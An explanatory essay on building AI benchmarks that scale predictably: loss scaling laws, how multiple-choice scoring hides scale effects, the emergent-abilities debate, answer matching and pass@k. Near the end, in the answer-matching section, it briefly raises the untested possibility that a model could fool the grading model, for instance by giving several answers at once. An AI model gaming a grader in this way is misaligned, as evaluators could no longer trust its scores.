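# Building AI evaluations that scale predictably, make sense to people and go beyond multiple choice

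## What a predictable and interpretable evaluation is, and why it is hard to build

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for finding out what an AI model can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for turning the model's answers into a score. Benchmarks work like standardised school tests, and their results have changed the course of the field more than once. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two cases. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the AI methods of the day did no better than plain statistics, which helped cause a long shortage of funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and the deep learning boom followed.

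*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are programs that learn from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The evaluator can't observe the reasoning directly, only whether the model's answer matches the key.

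Benchmark items are mostly either multiple-choice, where the model picks one of several listed options, or free-form, where it writes its own answer, which may be a number, an essay or a working program. Free-form items are closer to how people use these systems, but the answers have to be marked. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that this is difficult to do robustly, especially when an answer is partly right. As a shortcut, some benchmark builders use a program to extract a short string from the written answer and compare it with the key. Others list the options and treat the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 40.0% of benchmarks used multiple choice at least in part, and 18.5% used nothing else.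 Free response was slightly more common, at 46.4%, but 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which works only where a correct answer has one expected form.

Shortcuts like these raise the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site. The best-scoring models are exactly the ones trained on that site. Their scores are reproducible, but they measure memory for particular solutions, and the conclusion that these models can code is false.

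*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to decide whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct before they look for evidence. A criterion is an outcome outside the test, such as whether a client accepted the work, while a construct is an abstraction that no one can observe directly, such as coding ability.

### Training compute and the scaling law for loss

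Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Marin, a team that openly releases its models and training recipes, describes a model in *About Delphi* with about 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens. The formula gives about 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ that Marin lists for the run.

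During pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss. At each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the logarithm and flips the sign. The loss is the average of these values, so lower is better. It falls with compute along a strikingly regular curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

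L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. With b = −0.05, to pick a value for illustration, ten thousand times the compute shrinks that term to about 63% of its size. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. A formula of this kind is a scaling law.

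To make a forecast, researchers fit the constants on small training runs and then plug in the compute of the large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 shortly after its run began, using no partial results from that run, only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It forecast the final loss very accurately. Marin registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model in advance, fitted it with 300 times less compute than the run used, and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

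### Three demands that come apart

The success with loss suggests three properties that an ideal evaluation would have. It would be scaling-predictable, meaning that measurements on small models suffice to forecast a large model's score. It would be human-interpretable, meaning that a non-specialist could relate the score to a known task or amount of work. Its scores would also track usefulness, so that models with higher scores would do better at the work people give them. Many measures have one or two of these properties, and achieving one can make another harder to achieve.

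Loss is the clearest case of a number that can be forecast but means little to an outsider. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability than before, in the geometric mean. Nobody can tell from that whether the model can now draft a contract or find a bug in a payroll system. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that loss is also hard to translate into effects on society, such as effects on labour or harms. Even specialists criticise loss. In *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) praises its smoothness but considers it a flawed signal of how well a model will do on the tasks its developers care about.

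Exam results, by contrast, are easy to understand but hard to predict. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom 10%. Most people can grasp what that means without technical knowledge. But OpenAI describes successful forecasts only for loss and for a set of short programming problems, and it acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline instead of the improvement that occurred.

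That case is unusual, but accuracy is also hard to forecast in more ordinary cases. Marin notes that the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. On a test with four options per item, small models would all score around 25%, and forecasters couldn't tell from those scores where accuracy will begin to rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of forecasting to the wrong options, whose probabilities also shift as models grow.

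Prediction is difficult but not impossible. The same paper cites earlier work in which averages over many benchmarks followed clearer trends than single tasks did. Marin forecasts accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice suite covering 57 subjects, by first forecasting the underlying probabilities and then converting them into accuracy.

A score can also be easy to understand and reasonably predictable but still mislead people about an AI's ability to do useful work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from twelve open-source software projects. An agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change resolves the issue. A score of 60% means the agent passed the tests on 60% of the issues, which is about as easy to understand as a benchmark score can be.

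Researchers have also made some progress in forecasting this score. Early in 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would reach 87%, and agents with a simple, untuned set-up 54%. The method fits a straight line from a model's release date to its overall rating in a public contest between chatbots, then an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. When tested on past results from six other benchmarks, it had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points for leading models. This forecast is looser than the one for loss because it is based on a model's release date rather than the size of its training run.

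*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgments of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these, a sign of how much such judgments vary. METR scaled the agents' results against that 68%. Even so, the rate at which maintainers would accept the agents' work was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the agents' changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written.

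The study doesn't show that agents are unable to satisfy a maintainer, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR acknowledges that later models might perform differently. But the study does give fairly strong reason not to read a score as "resolves 60% of issues", which is how an outsider would read it.

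Such gaps are to be expected, because a program cannot easily check everything that matters in a piece of work. Automated marking is cheap and consistent, and it makes large evaluations possible. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body that brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns that choosing to automate can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones they care about. Complete real-world tasks are also rare, appearing in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

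An evaluation can also become less useful over time. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but later stopped using it because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark material (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### Who needs forecasts, and for which decisions

Developers have the most immediate use for predictable evaluations. OpenAI explained in the case of GPT-4 that extensive tuning of the model is not feasible for a very large training run, so engineers need methods that behave the same way at small and large scale. Patel lists the questions developers face, such as which text to train on, whether a new recipe for the later stages of training helps, and whether a different architecture is worth the switch. A forecast also gives them some idea of the return on an extremely expensive run before the money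 is spent. For many of these choices, a score that outsiders cannot interpret is good enough, as long as it ranks the candidates correctly.

Safety teams need forecasts as well as rankings. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model calls for stricter precautions, and they want warning before a model reaches one. Pimpale and colleagues give this as a main reason for forecasting the capabilities of AI agents. OpenAI includes forecasting coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks from its models. In the GPT-4 report, it argued that knowing a model's likely capabilities before training improves decisions about safety and deployment. A forecast that is right on average may still miss a jump in the ability a threshold concerns, and the precautions would then come late.

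Schaeffer and colleagues note that governments and economists want the same forecasts, for regulation, taxation and estimates of economic impact. A loss value is of little use to these readers. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, opens with the question most people would ask, whether AI can do their job, and observes that most benchmarks so far have covered much narrower tasks. Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The index is useful for detecting whether progress has sped up, but Epoch AI admits that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if the index measured something that translates directly into real-world impact. It hopes that a point on the index might correspond to an amount of revenue.

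Public bodies have begun to work on evaluation methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for independent evaluators because it expects businesses and governments to need them when deciding how to adopt AI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge."

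### Where the question comes from

The term "scaling-predictable evaluations" goes back to a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which came out of a dispute over emergent abilities. Researchers had used that name for benchmark results that stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply. Others replied that some of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics and too few samples, and a third group found jumps that remained when the metric was changed. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why scores on specific tasks should be so much harder to predict than loss.

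They wanted evaluations that are both predictable with scale and closely tied to real-world uses, and acknowledged that their own study fell well short of that. It covered only multiple-choice tests scored from the model's probabilities. In an appendix on future work, they called studying evaluations in which the model writes its own answer a particularly important next step, and warned that scoring such answers might also weaken the relationship between performance and loss. They had also explained past results without forecasting any. A useful method, they wrote, should identify a sudden change in accuracy well in advance, and researchers can test whether it does by backtesting, which means predicting a known result using only earlier or smaller models.

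To meet all three demands, an evaluation needs a scoring rule that doesn't hide the effect of scale, repeated attempts that yield a success-rate curve forecasters can extend, and a measure of difficulty that gives the forecast number a meaning. It also needs tasks that resemble real work, sound marking, and a check of its scores against what happens outside the test.

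## How multiple-choice scoring hides the effect of scale

A model's loss and its multiple-choice accuracy are calculated from the same probabilities, so if only the loss follows a smooth curve as compute increases, the difference must come from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the probabilities through each step from loss to accuracy and measured where their relationship with compute weakens.

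### From log-likelihood to accuracy

A multiple-choice question might be "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The scoring program gives the model the question and records the probability the model assigns to each option as the text that comes next.

The chain starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text:

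log p_vocab(correct)

This is the loss with its sign flipped, computed for one answer instead of averaged over a large body of text. The label "vocab" means that the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so "Canberra" shares that probability with every other way the text could continue, including "a city" and "not Sydney". If the answer is several tokens long, its log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log-likelihoods.

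Taking the exponential turns the log-likelihood back into an ordinary probability, p_vocab(correct). Nothing is lost here, since a higher log-likelihood always means a higher probability. The program then throws away every continuation that isn't on the list and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1:

p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σᵢ p_vocab(option i)

From these rescaled probabilities come the scores that benchmark builders publish. Accuracy on the item is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, adds up the squared errors over all options:

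Brier = Σᵢ (yᵢ − p_choices(option i))²

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and higher is worse.

Suppose a small model gives Canberra a probability of 0.04, Sydney 0.02, and Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each, while a larger model gives Canberra 0.08 and Sydney 0.10, with the other two unchanged.

| Quantity | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
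| log p_vocab(correct) | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| p_vocab(correct) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| p_choices(correct) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small one did, and a forecaster who looked only at the first two rows would report steady progress. But the probability of Sydney has risen even more, so the model now gets the item wrong.

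Programs differ in how they score the options. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a 2026 paper on measuring scaling laws, normalises each option's probability by its length in characters, so that long options aren't penalised just for their length. A bigger difference is whether the prompt includes the options, which affects the shape of the curve a good deal. On MMLU the prompt normally lists them under the letters A to D and asks the model to pick one. In the "cloze" format the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the full text of each option as a continuation, as in the Canberra example.

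### Where the link with compute weakens

The study used five openly available model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The twelve benchmarks included MMLU, the school science questions of ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag. For each benchmark item, Schaeffer and colleagues computed the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises in step with compute, and 0 means no relationship. They then looked at the spread of these correlations across each benchmark's items, which an average would have hidden.

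On ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood to p_vocab did not change rank correlations. With p_choices, which also depends on the other answer options, only about 40% of items were still above 0.75. Switching from p_choices to the Brier score changed little, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

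The other benchmarks followed the same pattern. The researchers summarised each distribution of correlations with four statistics, including the mean and median, and checked how often the measures ranked as expected, from log-likelihood, the most strongly correlated with compute, to accuracy, the least. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson correlation, and in 85.6% and 90.4% with two rank-based correlations.

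Part of the last drop, from p_choices to accuracy, occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot follow compute closely. If only the last of eight evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of a model from successive points in its training) gets an item right, the correlation is about 0.58, however orderly the underlying improvement was. This doesn't explain the larger drop at p_choices, because p_choices varies as continuously as the probabilities before it.

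For INCITE and LLM360, more compute in these data means only longer training, not a bigger model, because each contributed a single 7-billion-parameter model at several points in its training. INCITE was a slight outlier, which the researchers suspect is because benchmark material leaked into its training text.

The wrong options cause the drop. Suppose a model puts 0.4 of its probability on the correct answer to a four-option item. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and accuracy is 1, but if one wrong option has all 0.6, accuracy is 0. Accuracy is always 1 when the correct option has more than 0.5 and, with four options, always 0 when it has less than 0.25. Between those values, accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

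Such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of items the way measurement errors do in an average, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes an item's score only if it moves a wrong option above or below the correct answer, and then the whole item flips. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on every item of a four-option benchmark, the wrong options average 0.2 however the remaining 0.6 is divided among them. Yet the benchmark score is 100% if the 0.6 is divided evenly and 0% if one wrong option gets all of it. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires knowing how probability is divided among the wrong options on each item.

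In the five model families, the probabilities of the right and wrong options both tended to rise as compute increased. This is plausible, since if a question's four options are all Australian cities, a model that has learnt to expect the name of one will favour all four over "a city". But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, but left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

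The Brier score is continuous but still hard to forecast. It is computed from p_choices, where the effect of scale is already obscured, so it also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options. If the model puts 0.4 on the correct answer, the score is 0.48 when the rest is spread evenly over three wrong options and 0.72 when it all goes to one of them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

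That finding revised a remedy three of the same researchers had proposed a year earlier. The dispute began when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a more ordinary explanation of the jumps in benchmark results. Suppose the loss per token, L(N), follows a scaling law in the number of parameters N. The probability p of getting one token right is then exp(−L(N)), which rises smoothly. But if the answer has n tokens and the marker accepts it only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly that probability multiplied by itself n times:

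accuracy ≈ p^n

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model with a 50% success rate on each step completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. On a chart of whole-task success, the model appears not to improve for a long time and then to improve suddenly, even though its success rate on each step never jumped.

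The three researchers acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, although their formula assumes they are. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) avoids this assumption by defining the per-step probability as the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. The multiplication is then exact if this chance is the same at every step.

If the marker instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected count is about n(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. Over the same range, the expected number of errors on the ten-step task falls from 5 to 1 to 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this by having four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them,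 performance improved steadily.

They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot detect a low success rate. A model that gets one question in a thousand right will usually get none right on a test of a hundred. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, about as the formula predicts.

For models they couldn't run themselves, the researchers used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead. The researchers could also create jumps by changing the scoring, and an image classifier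 that improved gradually looked emergent when they gave credit only for getting several images right in a row.

They claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out such abilities in language models. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Jumps that remain below a loss threshold

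Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets. They plotted scores against the loss each model had reached, rather than against size or compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large model trained for less time if their losses were equal.

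On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by this pattern, in which performance above chance is zero while the loss L is above a threshold η, and follows some function f(L) that improves as L falls below it.

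To test whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, but the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they showed that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always puts full confidence in option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 therefore counts as progress, and the models reached that only after passing the threshold.

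Du and colleagues raised the same complaint about the LaMDA result. They suspected that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curve would mostly reflect smaller models becoming less badly wrong.

They also objected to using the likelihood of the correct answer by itself, because the right and wrong options can both become more probable. The model has then learnt what an answer looks like but not which one is right. In earlier work that they cite, the probabilities of right and wrong options began to separate only at the end of training. Schaeffer and colleagues identified the same movement in the wrong options as the obstacle to forecasting. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The likelihood of the correct answer is easy to forecast partly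 because it leaves out the comparison between right and wrong options, which is what the test is about.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their loss threshold of 2.2 cannot be compared across laboratories, because loss depends on the training text and on how it is split into tokens. They tried smooth metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, so the ten-step arithmetic could still account for some of the flat stretch on GSM8K, where a model must complete several steps to reach a single exact answer.

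### What later work changed

Later work found that some of the jump on MMLU comes from the question format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, but the difference almost vanished in the cloze format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, the two generations were level. When the options were listed under letters instead, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than learning more of the facts being tested.

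The researchers then trained the older models further on up to 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. After this training, MMLU accuracy began to rise above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, down from about 10²². A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%. The metric was accuracy both before and after the training. Switching to the Brier score without the extra training left the jump in place, which supports Du and colleagues on that point. But the effect of the extra training suggests that their threshold partly reflects when a model learns to handle lettered options.

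*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers similar evidence from a single training run. The model could complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps and answer an open question after 85,000, but it became competent at multiple choice only after 99,000. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would have concluded that the model acquired the knowledge later than it did.

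For anyone who wants to forecast, a practical consequence is to use the cloze format, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to scale more smoothly even with accuracy as the score. Another is to go back to the start of the chain. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested a measure called bits per byte, which divides the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by the answer's length:

bits per byte = −log₂ p_vocab(correct) / length in bytes

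"Canberra" is eight bytes long, so in the invented example the small model scores 0.58 bits per byte and the larger one 0.46, where lower is better. Compared with each benchmark's usual score, bits per byte reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 73.3% of benchmarks. It also improved "decision accuracy" at small scale on 90.0% of them. *DataDecide* (2025) defines decision accuracy as the share of pairs of training-data recipes for which the recipe that does better in small experiments also does better at the larger scale. The gains were greatest on tasks that small models can't do at all, most of which ask for a written answer. Bits per byte doesn't show whether the wrong answers gained probability along with the correct one, so a forecaster still has to convert it into accuracy, using one of the methods described in the section after next.

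Other work suggests that a single curve is weaker evidence for either side than it seemed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on tasks such as addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor, with little in between. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on which cluster each run landed in. The gradual effect of scale may therefore be to raise the chance of landing in the good cluster.

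Some abrupt changes seem to be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring thresholds can make gradual improvement look sudden, but still finds discontinuous behaviour with continuous measures taken inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checks to make before claiming that an ability has emerged. Researchers should use a continuous score where they can, separate easy items from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

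The loss-based view has held up well for models trained on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite work showing that such models have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in architecture or tokenizer. Performance on single tasks is less predictable. They cite another study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and they judge that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

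### Whether the abrupt score is the useful one

Some researchers object to smoothing these curves at all. They argue that all-or-nothing scores may best reflect real usefulness, so a jump in them matters whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues mention this argument in their 2024 paper.

Suppose the ten-step task is a bank transfer, which is worthless if any step goes wrong. A model that improves from 90% to 99% per step gains nine points on the smooth measure, but the share of transfers that succeed rises from about 35% to about 90%. The abrupt score describes this improvement better. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of when people adopt AI, makes a similar argument. Users depend on how reliable a system is at the task in front of them, given how serious a mistake would be, and its average error may be a poor guide to that.

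The answer is different if someone can check the work and repair it quickly. Over ten steps, the first model makes one error on average and the second makes 0.1. If each repair takes a minute, the smooth count of errors roughly equals the minutes of repair needed, and the first model's score of 35% greatly understates how useful it already was. Which score deserves priority depends on what a partly correct result is worth, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo knew of no study of whether people's own judgments of quality have such thresholds.

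The argument is also a weak defence of multiple-choice accuracy. Some of the competition between options matters in practice, because a model that prefers Sydney to Canberra as Australia's capital would mislead a real user too. But users ask questions without listing options, so the model could give many other wrong answers. The test compares the right answer with only three alternatives that the test writer chose, and a different three could have produced a jump in accuracy at a different scale.

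For tasks where only complete success counts, a forecaster can predict the success rate per step, which changes smoothly with scale, and convert it to a success rate for the whole task, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the true rate is 99% per step and the forecast is 97%, the predicted success rate for a ten-step task is 74% instead of 90%. Measuring whole-task success directly while it is still very low is safer, but it requires many attempts at each item.

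## Success rates on free-form answers

Counting successes over many attempts requires a rule for deciding whether each written answer is right. Which rule to use depends mainly on how many forms a right answer can take.

### Marking a written answer

"1/2", "0.5" and "50%" may all answer the same question correctly, but exact matching accepts only the form in the answer key. In mathematics, evaluators can avoid this problem by using software that checks whether two expressions are equal. In programming, they can run the code.

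*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem describes what a function should do, and the model writes the function. The answer counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which are short checks that the function returns the right output for a given input. Comparing the code with a reference solution wouldn't work, because very different programs can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a common measure of textual similarity.

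Wrong code can still pass unit tests, and HumanEval has only 7.7 tests per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests and found that almost all success rates dropped, by up to 19.3% with one attempt per problem and up to 28.9% with 100 attempts.

Most questions have answers in prose, which can't be checked by running them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) recommends answer matching for these questions. The model under test answers the question without seeing any options. A second model then judges whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer.

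To show why the options should go, they trained a small model (Qwen3-4B) to pick the correct option without ever seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Other researchers made GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, partly because models could guess so many of HellaSwag's answers. The small model scored 87% on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag. Wrong options written by a language model seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU's four options to ten, and accuracy without the question rose even though a random guess was less likely to be right.

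None of this proves that models use clues in the options when they can also see the question. The small model had special training to answer without the question, and without that training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. But a high score could come partly from the options, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

Chandak and colleagues then compared several marking methods on hard competition mathematics, where software can establish which written answers are correct. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the software, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.72 when it judged the written answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it matched the written answers against the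 reference.

The cloze format came last, at 0.07. Cloze scores barely predicted which of these problems the model could solve by writing out an answer, probably because the format gives a model no room to reason before it answers. This is inconvenient for forecasters, because cloze scores rise more smoothly with compute than scores on lettered options do.

The researchers graded 800 prose answers by hand, using questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Without the options, some models changed places in the rankings, and the best score on GPQA Diamond was only 60%, so models still had room to improve on a test that had looked nearly saturated. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to work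 through.

The method needs questions with a single correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, and removing the unsuitable ones cut the two datasets by more than half. The method also doesn't suit summaries, translations or long professional work, which have no single reference answer. The biggest gap is that Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. This seems likely to matter because developers train models to do well on benchmarks.

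### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Once each answer is either right or wrong, an evaluator can let the model try the same item many times. The usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model has probability p of solving an item in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its items. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their model, Codex, solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the formula gives chances of about 100%, 84% and 5% of solving each problem at least once. With a hundred attempts, the chance for the hardest problem rises to 39%.

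The evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate into the formula instead gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator draws two attempts to estimate it. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 0%. One succeeds half the time, which gives 75%, and both succeed a quarter of the time, which gives 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

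Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. In the example with two attempts, the formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% for the three outcomes, and the average weighted by their probabilities is the true 75%. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

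Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is useful mainly to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% with a hundred attempts per problem, but 44.5% when the researchers kept only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability.

### Why forecasters fit the negative logarithm

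The negative logarithm of a pass rate can fall along a power law, from very large values for a model that almost never succeeds towards zero for a model that always does. The pass rate itself can't keep rising along a power law because it can't go above 100%.

There is also a reason to expect a power law here. The negative log-probability of a particular answer is the sum of its tokens' losses. If each loss shrinks as the same power of compute, so does the sum:

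−log(pass rate) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants to be fitted. The argument is only a rough one, since most problems have many correct solutions and some of the loss may never go away.

OpenAI used this approach to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and fitted the curve to results from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were good overall, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

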